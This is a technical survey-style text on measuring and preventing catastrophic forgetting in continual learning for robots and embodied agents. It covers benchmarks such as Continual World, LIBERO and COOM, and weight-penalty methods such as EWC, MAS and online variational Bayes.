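Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, showed that a classifier can beat random guessing on real image streams without using the images. Their "blind" classifier predicts the most common of the last few labels. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, copying the previous label gave 50% accuracy, while random guessing gave 0.01%. On the 39 million photographs that Ghunaim and colleagues used, the blind classifier reached 17%, against 2% for guessing.

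Neural networks can exploit the same pattern to reach high online accuracy while forgetting almost everything. Hammoud and colleagues took a pretrained network and trained only its final layer, using only the latest data. It scored 82% online accuracy on the landmarks, far above the existing methods they compared, but only 5% when they tested it at the end on held-out images from the whole stream.

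Their repair is to test on data from somewhat later in the stream. Instead of the next sample, the model predicts the one that arrives $S$ samples after it:

$$a_t=\mathbf 1\big[f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S})=y_{t+1+S}\big].$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the smallest value at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that the test data still resemble the recent training data in other ways. It was 256 samples for the landmarks and 16,384 for the larger stream. With this change, the network trained only on recent data scored about 70 points lower on the landmarks, while the scores of networks trained on random samples from the whole past hardly changed and were now higher.

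There may be no suitable delay for measuring a household robot's near-future accuracy. If its owners only ask it to carry things for a month, the same few actions may remain common throughout, and a delay long enough to break that pattern could mean testing the robot on a different set of jobs. Near-future accuracy also can't show that the robot has forgotten how to heat things if nobody asks for heating in the period it covers. Hammoud and colleagues also report retention across the whole stream, and a robot needs a similar test of its old skills.

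### Whether a skill is erased or only inaccessible

A success rate of zero doesn't show how much of a skill remains in the network. The policy may have lost everything it knew about heating, or a small change may have disrupted one action that the rest depends on. Relearning speed helps separate the two. The experimenter trains a copy of the network on the old task again and calculates

$$r=\frac{\text{steps to regain the earlier best score}}{\text{steps the first training took}}.$$

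If the robot first needed 10,000 steps to learn heating and later relearns it in 1,000, $r$ is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, and much of the skill probably survived. A value near 1 suggests that the robot is learning the skill from scratch again. Both runs should use the same data and training settings. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* used this test and found that a large pretrained policy generally recovered old skills much faster than a small policy trained from scratch.

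Fast relearning doesn't prove that the network remembers heating, because it has also learned other tasks since it was first trained on heating. Practice at carrying may have taught it to grasp objects better, which would help it learn to heat food even if it had forgotten everything specific to heating. A stricter test would compare it with a second network that learned the same tasks except heating. If the second network learned heating just as quickly, general ability would explain the speed without any surviving memory of heating.

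A related test is to train a new final layer on a frozen network, as Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues did. Both tests need data from the old task, which a deployed robot may no longer have. A good result on either test also doesn't mean the robot can do the task now. A robot that could relearn heating from ten demonstrations still can't heat the soup today, although knowing that ten are enough is useful to its owner.

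### Scoring a stream without labelling it for the learner

Experimenters can use task labels to score an agent even if it trains without them. The learner receives one unlabelled stream, while a separate evaluator keeps test episodes for each skill in the stream. The evaluator uses these to test the policy at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, and passes nothing back to the learner.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested a finer version of the score table that has a column for each test time instead of each task, with up to one test after every example. Each row becomes a curve that shows when the robot learned a skill, when it lost the skill and whether it recovered it.

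NBT needs adjusting because it uses the score just after a task ends, and tasks may overlap, fade out gradually or return months later. The best earlier score and windowed forgetting don't need an end point, so they are easier to apply. To use NBT, an experimenter has to choose and report a reference time for each skill, such as the end of its first long block of practice.

Evaluation can still leak task labels to the learner. Lei and colleagues test the agent on each new task at several points during training, then continue from the version that scored best. This is reasonable when the task boundaries are known, but in a task-free experiment it would reveal which task to optimise and when to stop. It can also inflate NBT slightly, because forgetting is then measured from the best of several noisy scores.

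Tuning can also leak information about later tasks. Pusch and colleagues chose learning rates by performance on all tasks at the end of training, and *Continual World* similarly tunes its settings on average performance. A household robot can't train on next year's tasks in advance to find the right learning rate. Tuning on one stream and scoring on another, with different tasks or a different order, would give a fairer estimate.

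In a natural stream, even evaluators may not know where one skill ends and another begins. They can then group tests by time, as Hammoud and colleagues did with images held back from the whole stream. For a robot, that could mean setting aside some episodes from each week. Testing on the training data would avoid holding out examples but can overstate forgetting. In one experiment by De Lange and colleagues, the largest fall in accuracy within 100 updates was 80 percentage points on training images and 65 on held-out ones.

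Recorded episodes are also limited because they show only whether an embodied agent's policy would choose the same action in the same situation, not whether it would complete the job after its own mistakes had changed what it saw. To measure success, the evaluator has to recreate the old situation, in a simulator or a real kitchen, and let the robot try again.

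## Which test designs expose forgetting in embodied tasks

Most tests of forgetting in embodied agents run in simulation, because a simulator can exactly recreate a kitchen the agent trained in earlier. The tests differ in what changes between tasks, how much practice the agent gets and whether the final test takes place somewhere new. These choices affect which methods look good. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to a network's weights, raised average final success from 5% to 60% in Wołczyk and colleagues' tests in Continual World, but in Liu and colleagues' LIBERO experiments it did worse than no protection against forgetting.

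### What each benchmark changes

Continual World consists of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, including hammering in a nail, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg. The arm learns each task by reinforcement learning for a million steps, then goes through all ten again. Its input is 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, with no camera images. Its policy has a separate output head for each task. Sequential fine-tuning finished with 5% average success, compared with 80% for PackNet, which reserves some weights for each task and then freezes them.

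*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) tests agents on three sequences of video games and four of household tasks. The game sequences use six Atari games, six games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, and 15 navigation tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeons. Agents were especially prone to forgetting in Atari and Procgen, while practice on early MiniHack tasks helped with later ones. In each household sequence, called CHORES, an agent learns three tasks in turn. Three of these sequences vary only the room, the type of job or the object, and the fourth, which is harder, varies several of these at once. Agents learned a little of the first task in each household sequence and, with one exception, almost nothing after that.

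*COOM*, by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, shows that a change in appearance alone can cause severe forgetting. It uses eight scenarios in the first-person video game Doom. In some sequences, the goal stays the same while the walls, enemies and obstacles change. In others, the goals change too and can conflict, since one scenario rewards hunting enemies and another rewards hiding from them. Each task is scored from 0, for random play, to 1, for an agent that has fully learned it. Under sequential fine-tuning over eight tasks, scores fell by an average of 0.75 when only the appearance changed and 0.48 when the goals changed as well. Over four tasks the order reversed, with losses of 0.63 and 0.71.

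A robot that learns to find new kinds of object can forget how to find the old ones. *C-NAV* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divided household objects into four groups and trained a robot on one group at a time, using human demonstrations. After each group, the robot had to find objects from all the groups so far, in homes it had never seen. By the end, without any method to prevent forgetting, success on earlier objects had fallen by about 40% on average. One robot that had just learned to find sofas went to a sofa when it should have gone to the bed. In the version with six kinds of object, final success was between 16% and 21%, depending on the network. A robot that always found the newest kind and never found the other five would score about 17%.

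Cudrano, Luo and Matteucci (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Forgetting and Transfer in Continual Visual Odometry*, studied a more basic skill, estimating how far a robot has just moved by comparing two camera images. They trained a network in 72 simulated apartments, one after another, and measured its error in past, current and future apartments. For roughly the first 30, training in one apartment improved the estimates everywhere. After that, it improved them only in the current apartment. The final test loss was nearly eight times that of a network trained on all the apartments together. Replaying stored samples, as many as one apartment provides, reduced the loss by about 40%. EWC and distillation did slightly worse than using no protection against forgetting.

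| | What changes | Length of sequence | Training per task | Do tasks return? | New scenes in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continual World** | Skill and object | 10 tasks, twice | 1 million steps | Yes | No, only new object positions |
| **CORA, games** | Game or dungeon | 6, 6 and 15 tasks | 5 million frames in Procgen, 50 million in Atari | Yes | In Procgen and MiniHack |
| **CORA, CHORES** | Room, job or object | 3 tasks, in four versions | About 1 million frames | In two versions | In one version |
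| **LIBERO** | Layout, object, goal or a mixture | 10 tasks in each group | 50 passes over 50 demonstrations | No | No |
| **COOM** | Appearance or goal | 4, 8 or 16 tasks | 200,000 steps | In the 16-task version | No, only new positions |
| **C-Nav** | Object to find | 4 stages | 25 passes | No | Yes |
| **Visual odometry** | Apartment | 72 apartments | Up to 40 passes | No | Yes |

All of these benchmarks switch tasks abruptly, and none changes the robot's body. Wołczyk and colleagues give hardware wear as one reason for robots to keep learning, but their benchmark doesn't include it.

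Testing in new scenes shows whether a robot has kept a general skill or only memorised a route through one house. But it makes low scores harder to interpret, because a robot that fails in an unfamiliar home may have forgotten the skill or never learned to use it elsewhere. Testing in future apartments, as Cudrano and colleagues did, helps separate these explanations. If the error is equally high in past and future apartments, the network has kept nothing specific to the past ones.

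### How LIBERO works

Studies of robot policies often use LIBERO, which has 130 simulated tasks. Each task comes with one written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people who controlled the robot remotely. Three groups of ten tasks vary one thing each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the correct bowl is in a different place in each task. In LIBERO-Object, it moves a different object in each task. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their positions stay the same while the job changes. The remaining 100 tasks mix these changes. Ten are longer and form LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, and the other 90 provide data for pretraining.

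The robot makes 50 passes over one task's demonstrations. Every five passes, the experimenters give it 20 attempts at the task, and afterwards they keep the version that did best. They then give that version 20 attempts at every earlier task, so each success adds five percentage points to a score.

The table shows results for a transformer policy with no pretraining on robot tasks. The first number in each cell is average success while learning a task, and the second is negative backward transfer (NBT).

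| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential fine-tuning** | 0.72, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.54, 0.63 |
| **Replay** | 0.65, 0.27 | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.64, 0.34 | 0.48, 0.32 |
| **EWC** | 0.23, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.69 | 0.32, 0.48 | 0.13, 0.22 |
| **PackNet** | 0.55, 0.07 | 0.60, 0.17 | 0.63, 0.06 | 0.22, 0.08 |

NBT can exceed the first number because NBT starts from the best version, while the first number also includes the early, unskilled versions. Sequential fine-tuning learned new tasks best in all four groups and then forgot nearly all of them. EWC has a fairly low NBT on the long tasks mainly because it hardly learned them. PackNet forgot least but learned the long tasks poorly. Liu and colleagues suspect that each task's share of the weights was too small.

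Pretraining on the 90 short tasks didn't reliably help later learning and sometimes made it worse. But the policies were small, and their pretraining data were narrower than a modern vision-language-action model's.

### Whether a retained skill still follows the instruction

LIBERO uses the same instruction for a task in training and in testing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions with labels such as "Task 5", they found no significant difference in learning or forgetting. A policy may therefore use the whole instruction as a name for the task, without connecting its words to objects and actions.

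Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, tested whether skills that seem retained survive a change of wording. They used eight methods to train policies on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks in turn, with only the original instructions. After each task, they tested all the tasks so far with the original instruction and five rewordings that kept its meaning, making 20 attempts with each version. After the last task, they also changed one part of the instruction, such as the object or its destination, so that the robot had to do something different.

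The table gives percentages for four of the methods. DMPEL, by Lei and colleagues, adds small expert modules and learns how to combine them.

| | NBT | Average success, original wording | Average success, reworded | Did only the new job after a changed instruction | Still did the old job after a changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential fine-tuning** | 76.5 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
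| **Replay** | 17.1 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 11.7 | 37.8 |
| **PackNet** | 15.4 | 53.3 | 46.9 | 8.2 | 42.6 |
| **DMPEL** | 0.0 | 78.3 | 70.3 | 21.7 | 44.7 |

DMPEL showed no forgetting by the usual measure, but rewording the instruction lowered its score by about eight points. When the instruction specified a different task, DMPEL performed the old task about twice as often as it correctly switched to the new one.

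Averaged over every stage of training, rewording the instructions lowered replay's success rate by 6.7 points. After the last task, it lowered the rate by 19.4 points, from 59% to about 40%. PackNet's success rate fell by only 1.2 points at that stage, from 53%. Replay scores higher in a standard LIBERO test, but PackNet would work better for an owner who doesn't remember the exact phrase.

PackNet's result may have little to do with language. PackNet receives the task's identity and uses it to select the right weights, so it could work without using the instruction. This would explain why it tends to continue the old task after the instruction changes.

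Raghavan and colleagues also gave the robots instructions that were impossible in the scene, such as ones that named a missing object. The robots started moving anyway in 83% to 92% of attempts, and DMPEL completed the original job in about half of them.

Sequential training may not have caused all of these failures. The researchers tested changed and impossible instructions only after the last task, so the policies may have ignored parts of the instruction from the start. A robot may also understand a new request but lack the skill to carry it out. The rewording results are stronger evidence because they cover every stage of training. But they come from fairly small policies trained on one phrasing per task, and large pretrained models may handle rewording better.

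### Designs that hide forgetting

Sequential fine-tuning would rank first in every LIBERO group if only the current task were tested. But testing all tasks so far after each new one takes 55 tests for ten tasks and 1,275 for 50. *Continual Robot Learning* (Powers, 2023) proposes measures for physical robots that require testing only in proportion to the number of tasks.

Tasks that are too easy or too similar can also make an agent look as if it remembers. If a robot learns to put soup in a basket and then learns to put ketchup in the same basket, it practices the first task while learning the second. Some pairs of MiniHack training tasks in CORA share a test environment, so training on one task can keep up the score on the other. Wołczyk and colleagues chose their ten tasks from a set of 50, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard to learn in a million steps.

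Very hard tasks hide forgetting because an agent thatEarns little reward on a task has little performance to lose. Tomilin and colleagues made harder versions of their eight Doom scenarios, expecting agents to forget them more easily. Measured forgetting under sequential fine-tuning instead dropped from 0.48 to 0.10, but the average score was only 0.02. CHORES has the same problem, and Powers and colleagues warn that its forgetting scores mean less when returns are so low.

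Task order matters partly because an agent has little time to forget the last tasks, so a skill that is easy to lose will seem safe if it comes ninth out of ten. Liu and colleagues tried five orders in LIBERO and got different scores, with a statistically significant difference for PackNet. In Continual World, another order left the main findings unchanged, and Yu and colleagues found that three different orders made little difference to their own method. An experimenter can't know in advance whether order will affect the results. Tomilin and colleagues still used one fixed order, because random orders would have needed far more runs than they could carry out.

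#### When the scene gives the task away

An Atari agent can tell from the screen whether it is playing *Space Invaders* or *Ms. Pac-Man*, but a household robot sees the same kitchen whether it has to heat the soup or put it away. Agents can still forget when each task looks different, as the Atari results show. But distinctive scenes help any method that has to recognise the task before acting, so its success on Atari games may not carry over to household tasks.

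Several benchmarks remove this clue. The MiniHack tasks all use the same graphics, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places. Some CHORES sequences stay in one room, so Powers and colleagues give the agent a picture of what it should achieve. In Continual World, the 12 input numbers can't identify the task, but the separate output heads reveal it. Tomilin and colleagues also used separate heads by default, and every method they tested did worse when they switched to a single shared head.

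### Gradual changes and returning tasks

A household rarely stops one activity on Monday and starts another on Tuesday. Suppose that heating gives way to carrying over $w$ episodes, and that $n$ counts episodes from the middle of the change. If the share of heating falls in a straight line, it is

$$p(n)=\frac12-\frac nw,\qquad -\frac w2\le n\le\frac w2.$$

A sharp switch at $n=0$ would give the robot the same total amount of heating practice, but with the gradual change, $w/8$ heating episodes come after the midpoint. For $w=1{,}000$, that is 125 episodes, compared with none under the sharp switch.

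Overlapping or "blurry" schedules, in which each period has one main task but includes a small share of others, have a similar effect. If 10% of the episodes in a carrying period are heating, 1,000 episodes include 100 chances to practise heating. This practice has the same function as a replay memory, so a low forgetting score is little evidence that the learning method prevents forgetting. Running sequential fine-tuning on the same schedule would show how much of the retention comes from the schedule. A test after a long period with no heating would show whether the skill lasts without practice.

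None of the seven benchmark designs in the table includes a gradual change between tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that Continual World can't test one, and Tomilin and colleagues chose sudden transitions. The best evidence about gradual change therefore still comes from experiments with image classifiers, such as those by Jin and colleagues.

When tasks recur, measured forgetting depends on when the test is run. Suppose a robot practises heating every fourth week, and its success rate falls from 0.9 just after practice to 0.3 just before the next round. A test just after practice shows no forgetting, while a test just before the next round shows a loss of 0.6. Powers and colleagues repeat their game sequences in cycles and average forgetting over the cycles. This lets them measure forgetting even for the last task in the list, but the average would hide any decline in forgetting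 from one cycle to the next.

Returning tasks can also show whether an agent relearns faster than it first learned. In Continual World, sequential fine-tuning didn't produce faster relearning. Its forward transfer fell from 0.32 on the first ten tasks to 0.08 when the same ten returned, partly because the agent empties its replay memory at every switch and begins by acting at random. Each returning task also gets a new output head, so practising it again doesn't refresh the old one. A household robot with one set of outputs could benefit more from repeated tasks.

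Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent with no protection against forgetting on a sequence of Doom tasks, repeating the sequence ten times. The agent reached about the same performance in about the same time in every cycle, and they concluded that it had not lost plasticity. The result also suggests that the agent retained little useful knowledge between cycles, since such knowledge should have made relearning faster.

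### How many tests are online, task-free and embodied

Few tests combine all three features of the household robot's situation.

| | Online | Task-free | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continual World** | Partly, because the agent reuses stored steps within a task | No | Yes |
| **CORA** | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Yes, most clearly in CHORES |
| **LIBERO** | No | No | Yes |
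| **COOM** | Partly, for the same reason as Continual World | No | Yes |
| **C-Nav** | No | No | Yes |
| **Visual odometry** | No | No | Partly, because the network doesn't choose the movements |
| **Language-perturbed LIBERO** | No, with 10 passes per task | No | Yes |
| **Drone in four corridors** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **CL-ALFRED, the household agent's benchmark** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This small selection supports the claim that very few tests have all three features. CORA comes closest among the rest, because a suitable method could learn from its stream without a signal when the game or job changes. EWC, one of the methods that Powers and colleagues tested, requires that signal.

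Cudrano and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty for a robot that moves between homes. It can gather all its data from one apartment before training, train on one journey at a time, or learn from each observation as it arrives. They tested only the easiest, and their network still forgot. Powers considers learning from natural interaction in a home the true test of a continually learning robot, but judged it infeasible in 2023.

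### Whether researchers worry too much about forgetting

Wołczyk and colleagues argue that the field has come to "overly focus on catastrophic forgetting" and should give priority to forward transfer, the help that old skills give with new ones. In Continual World, EWC and two other weight penalties cut average forgetting from 0.73 to 0.02 or less, but their forward transfer was between −0.17 and −0.71. The agents kept their old skills by becoming worse at learning new tasks than an agent with no earlier training. Sequential fine-tuning had the highest forward transfer of the methods tested, at 0.20, while an agent that began each task from whichever earlier task helped most would reach about 0.46.

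LIBERO supports the same conclusion, because every form of protection against forgetting reduced success while learning. That reduction should matter to an owner who wants a robot to learn new jobs next month.

However, although sequential fine-tuning learned quickly, it ended Continual World with only 5% average success. Forgetting can also reduce transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a row, choosing a first task that helped with the third and a second that helped less or interfered with it. Learning the second task reduced the benefit of the first, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. The researchers conclude that memory matters for learning new tasks as well as for repeating old ones.

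Their case is also strongest under the conditions of their own benchmark. PackNet had no measurable forgetting there, but it was given the task's identity, the task boundaries and the number of tasks in advance. With image input and a single shared policy, replay still had an NBT of 0.27 to 0.43 in LIBERO, and the standard weight penalty failed in the 72 apartments. Forgetting is far from solved for agents that have to learn online without task labels, and a benchmark that measured only transfer would not detect it.

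## Protecting important weights without knowing when a task ends

A weight penalty lets a network keep training all its weights but charges it for moving the ones its old skills depend on. Once the network has learned a skill, the method saves a copy of the weights, $\theta^*$, and estimates how important each one is. Later training then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

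where $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. The method needs no old data, only two extra numbers per weight.

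The penalty approximates old losses that the agent can no longer compute. Once skill A is fully learned, moving the weights by $\Delta w$ raises its loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta w^\top H_A\Delta w$, and the penalty keeps only the diagonal entries of $H_A$. In the two-weight model, skill A depends only on the first weight, so $\Omega=(1,0)$. Training on B with this penalty leaves the first weight at 1 and moves the second to −2, which solves both tasks.

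Protecting both weights equally works much worse. With $\lambda=1$ and $\Omega=(1,1)$, training on B ends with the weights at (0.52, −0.64), where A's output is 0.52 instead of 1 and B's is −0.2 instead of −1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem on digits with scrambled pixels, where a uniform penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second.

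### How to estimate a weight's importance

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$\Omega_i=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The importance $\Omega_i$ is large when a small change in the weight would greatly change the probability of an answer $y$. EWC's justification is Bayesian. The old data make some values of the weights more probable than others, and this distribution becomes the prior for the new data. EWC approximates it by a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$, which is narrower for weights with a larger $\Omega_i$. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives, so it can replace $H_A$.

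Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), from Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measures how much each weight affects the network's output $F$, whether or not that output is correct:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\lVert F(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

"Memory Aware Synapses" (MAS) argues that measures based on the loss work poorly at a minimum, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The two-weight model, for example, already gets A exactly right, so the squared gradient of its loss on the correct answer is zero for both weights, and neither would be protected. EWC avoids this if it averages the squared gradient over the answers the model considers possible, which gives (1, 0). MAS gives (2, 0), so it also leaves the second weight free.

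MAS doesn't need correct answers to measure importance, so a robot could measure it on whatever it sees while working. Situations that come up often would then contribute more to $\Omega$. *Memory Aware Synapses* presents this as an advantage, because a network with limited capacity has to forget something and may as well forget what it doesn't use. That would suit a surveillance camera with a fixed view better than a household robot whose owners seldom ask it to heat something but still expect it to be able to.

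### Letting the loss decide when to consolidate

Both methods need to know when to consolidate, that is, when to measure $\Omega$ and save $\theta^*$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already tried to determine this without outside signals on sets of ten Atari games. Their agent kept a statistical model of each game's observations and added a new one when none of the existing models fitted recent data well. It consolidated whenever it inferred a switch between games. On a scale where 10 means at least human level in all ten games, an agent without EWC stayed below 1, while the agent with EWC learned several games. Supplying the true labels improved the result only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and the agent also had a separate replay memory and a few separate weights for each game it inferred.

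The task-free algorithm of Aljundi and colleagues instead watches the training loss, on the theory that a low, steady loss means the network has learned something worth keeping. It applies MAS as follows:

1. The network receives a few new samples and takes one or more gradient steps. Each step lowers the loss on the new samples, the loss on a small buffer of difficult ones, and the weight penalty.
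2. The algorithm adds the losses from the first of these steps to a sliding window that covers the last five updates.
3. If the window's mean and variance are both below set thresholds, the algorithm consolidates. It measures importance on the buffer, averages the result with all earlier estimates and saves the current weights as $\theta^*$.
4. It can't consolidate again until it detects a peak, which happens when the window's mean rises above the last plateau's mean plus one standard deviation.
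5. The buffer keeps whichever new and stored samples have the highest loss.

In the invented example below, a drone chooses among three steering directions. Its loss starts at 1.1, the value that guessing would give. For brevity, the window holds three losses, and the algorithm checks it only when it is full. The thresholds are 0.5 for the mean and 0.02 for the variance.

| Update | Loss | Mean of last three | Result |
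|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.80 | Still learning |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | Still learning |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | Plateau: first consolidation, window emptied |
| 6–8 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.23 | Low, but no peak since the last plateau |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.33 | A new corridor begins, but no peak yet |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.57 | Peak: the mean is above 0.48 |
| 11–12 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.60 | Learning the new corridor |
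| 13 | 0.4 | 0.43 | Plateau: second consolidation |

At update 5 the standard deviation is 0.08, so the mean has to exceed 0.48 to count as a peak. The algorithm detects the new corridor one update late, which does little harm because the penalty has been active since update 5. But the saved weights also date from update 5, and the drone kept improving until update 8, so the penalty pulls the network towards a slightly worse version of the skill.

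Averaging the importance estimates can also weaken the protection of older skills, though Aljundi and colleagues found that adding them up, as MAS normally does, would produce very large values and unstable training. If a weight matters only for heating, and one consolidation during heating is followed by nine during carrying, the average gives that weight a tenth of its original protection. An average that halves the influence of old estimates each time would reduce it to 1/512, and in their tests this kind of average made accuracy fluctuate more. Each consolidation also replaces $\theta^*$ with the current weights, so if the network has already lost part of a skill, the penalty starts to preserve the damaged version.

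### The drone and the TurtleBot

In the four-corridor experiment, where the laser-guided expert steered the drone, Aljundi and colleagues trained three networks per method, each from different random starting weights. The networks trained with the penalty kept more of their accuracy in the early corridors than those trained without it.

A longer run covered ten corridors in about 20 minutes of flight, or roughly 10,000 frames. Total accuracy reached 80% with the penalty and 70% without it. But the networks failed to learn some corridors at all, because the buffer held too many examples of some steering directions and too few of others. Storing equal numbers of examples for each direction fixed this, and the protected networks then did better in all but the last corridors. In some old corridors, the unprotected networks caught up by relearning the same skill in a new corridor.

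In the four-corridor test, accuracy measured the network's agreement with the expert on the frames used for training, so it doesn't show whether the drone could fly through a corridor by itself. Because the expert controlled the drone, the network's mistakes also had no effect on the frames it received next.

The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drove itself around an arena with a large yellow object in the middle and had to avoid collisions. A laser-based expert supplied the correct steering for each frame. The network had first trained in a similar simulation. Each run took about 20 minutes and 300 gradient steps, and the researchers trained three models per method. Collisions fell faster with the penalty, but results varied more between runs.

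Nothing in the arena changed during training, so the benefit had to come from steadier learning. For example, after hitting something on its left, the robot gets a series of lessons in turning right, which it shouldn't overlearn before it meets an obstacle on its right. The experiment is evidence that the penalty helps with the interference an agent causes by its own movements, but it doesn't test whether a robot keeps an old skill while learning a different one. Training also paused after each collision while the robot automatically turned away from the obstacle. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard for continual learning that excludes resets, partly because they can rescue an agent from bad situations.

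Aljundi and colleagues also tested the algorithm on faces in television series. After training on six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in order, it recognised actors as accurately as a network that had trained once on shuffled scenes.

### Where the detector can fail

A steady, low loss may mean only that the current data is easy. If 90% of a corridor's frames call for flying straight, a network that ignores the camera and always gives "straight" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.39, and a loss of 0.11 at every step of a long straight stretch. Both are below the drone's threshold of 0.5, although the network can't steer. The buffer is a partial safeguard because the window also includes the loss on stored samples, which a stored turn would raise, but this works only if the drone has already encountered some turns. A robot that drives itself could get stuck in an easy corner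 and consolidate the habits that keep it there.

Gradual change causes the opposite problem. If a new corridor blends slowly into the old one, the network may adapt quickly enough to keep its loss between 0.3 and 0.4. The mean never reaches 0.48, so the algorithm never consolidates again and adds no protection for what the drone learns in the new corridor. Lowering the threshold for a peak would help here but would also cause more false alarms. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) gives the example of a robot that handles objects whose weight is distributed in different ways. As the mix of objects shifts, there may be no correct place to draw a boundary, in which case better detection wouldn't solve the problem.

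Mislabelled examples can fill the buffer. If the laser range finder gives a wrong reading in one frame out of 100, then 10,000 frames produce 100 mislabelled examples, and the drone's buffer holds only 40. These examples keep a high loss as long as the network steers correctly, so the buffer keeps them and discards good ones. The network then trains on wrong labels at every update. MAS doesn't use labels, so the wrong ones don't directly distort its importance estimates, but the estimates still come from an odd selection of images.

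The thresholds are also hard to choose. According to Aljundi and colleagues, the penalty has no effect if both are too low, while thresholds that are too high preserve irrelevant details and slow learning. They found that the mean threshold could be fairly high as long as the variance threshold was low. They also found that protection sometimes slows adaptation, especially when the new data are more informative than the old. The formula shows why. If the new loss has curvature $h$ along a weight, and nothing else changes, the weight moves only

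$$\frac{h}{h+\lambda\Omega_i}$$

of the way to its new best value. When $\lambda\Omega_i$ is three times $h$, that is a quarter of the way, however long the training lasts. The weight can move further only after the next consolidation resets its anchor.

### Updating importance at every step

A learner that updates its importance estimates continuously does not need to detect plateaus. Some methods that appear to update continuously still rely on task boundaries. For example, *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses online EWC, which keeps one running total, $\tilde F_t=\gamma\tilde F_{t-1}+F_t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This saves storage, but $t$ counts tasks, and the method updates the total only when a task ends.

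*Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a rule that runs at every step and stores no old weights. It lowers a weight's learning rate when that weight has recently changed a lot, then slowly restores the rate once the weight stops changing. If a robot carries boxes for months, the weights it needs only for heating might therefore lose their protection. The network also uses a task code to protect particular groups of weights.

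The most direct alternative is to apply Bayes' rule to every batch. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, give each weight a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which represents uncertainty about its correct value. For each batch, the algorithm draws several random versions of the network, $\theta_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. It measures their gradients and updates both numbers:

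$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i-\eta\,\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}\right],$$

$$\sigma_i\leftarrow\sigma_i\sqrt{1+\left(\tfrac12\sigma_iE_i\right)^2}-\tfrac12\sigma_i^2E_i,\qquad E_i=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}\varepsilon_i\right].$$

The size of each step depends on $\sigma_i^2$, so uncertain weights change more quickly than well-established ones. $E_i$ is approximately $\sigma_i$ times the curvature of the loss along that weight. The uncertainty shrinks when the loss curves upwards and stays the same when the loss is flat.

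Suppose both weights in the two-weight model start with $\sigma=0.5$. One update on A lowers the first weight's $\sigma$ to 0.44 and leaves the second's at 0.5. After 100 updates, the same gradient moves the second weight about 26 times as far as the first. Training on B then changes mostly the second weight, and the algorithm needs no signal that A has ended.

The original algorithm is task-free but not online, because it needs repeated passes over the data to converge. These passes also count the same evidence more than once, which can make the network too certain.

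A later version, *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2020), tested the method on ten scrambled-digit tasks that blended gradually into one another, with the equivalent of 20 passes through the data per task. The method finished with about 94% average accuracy, higher than EWC and MAS, which the researchers had adapted to update at every step.

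#### What separate uncertainties leave out

Treating each weight separately can penalize the wrong changes. If the two-weight model learns B first, moving the weights along (0.8, −0.6) does no harm, because B's output stays the same. A diagonal estimate still penalizes that move, at nearly half the correct rate for the most harmful direction. It penalizes the most harmful direction at only about half the correct rate.

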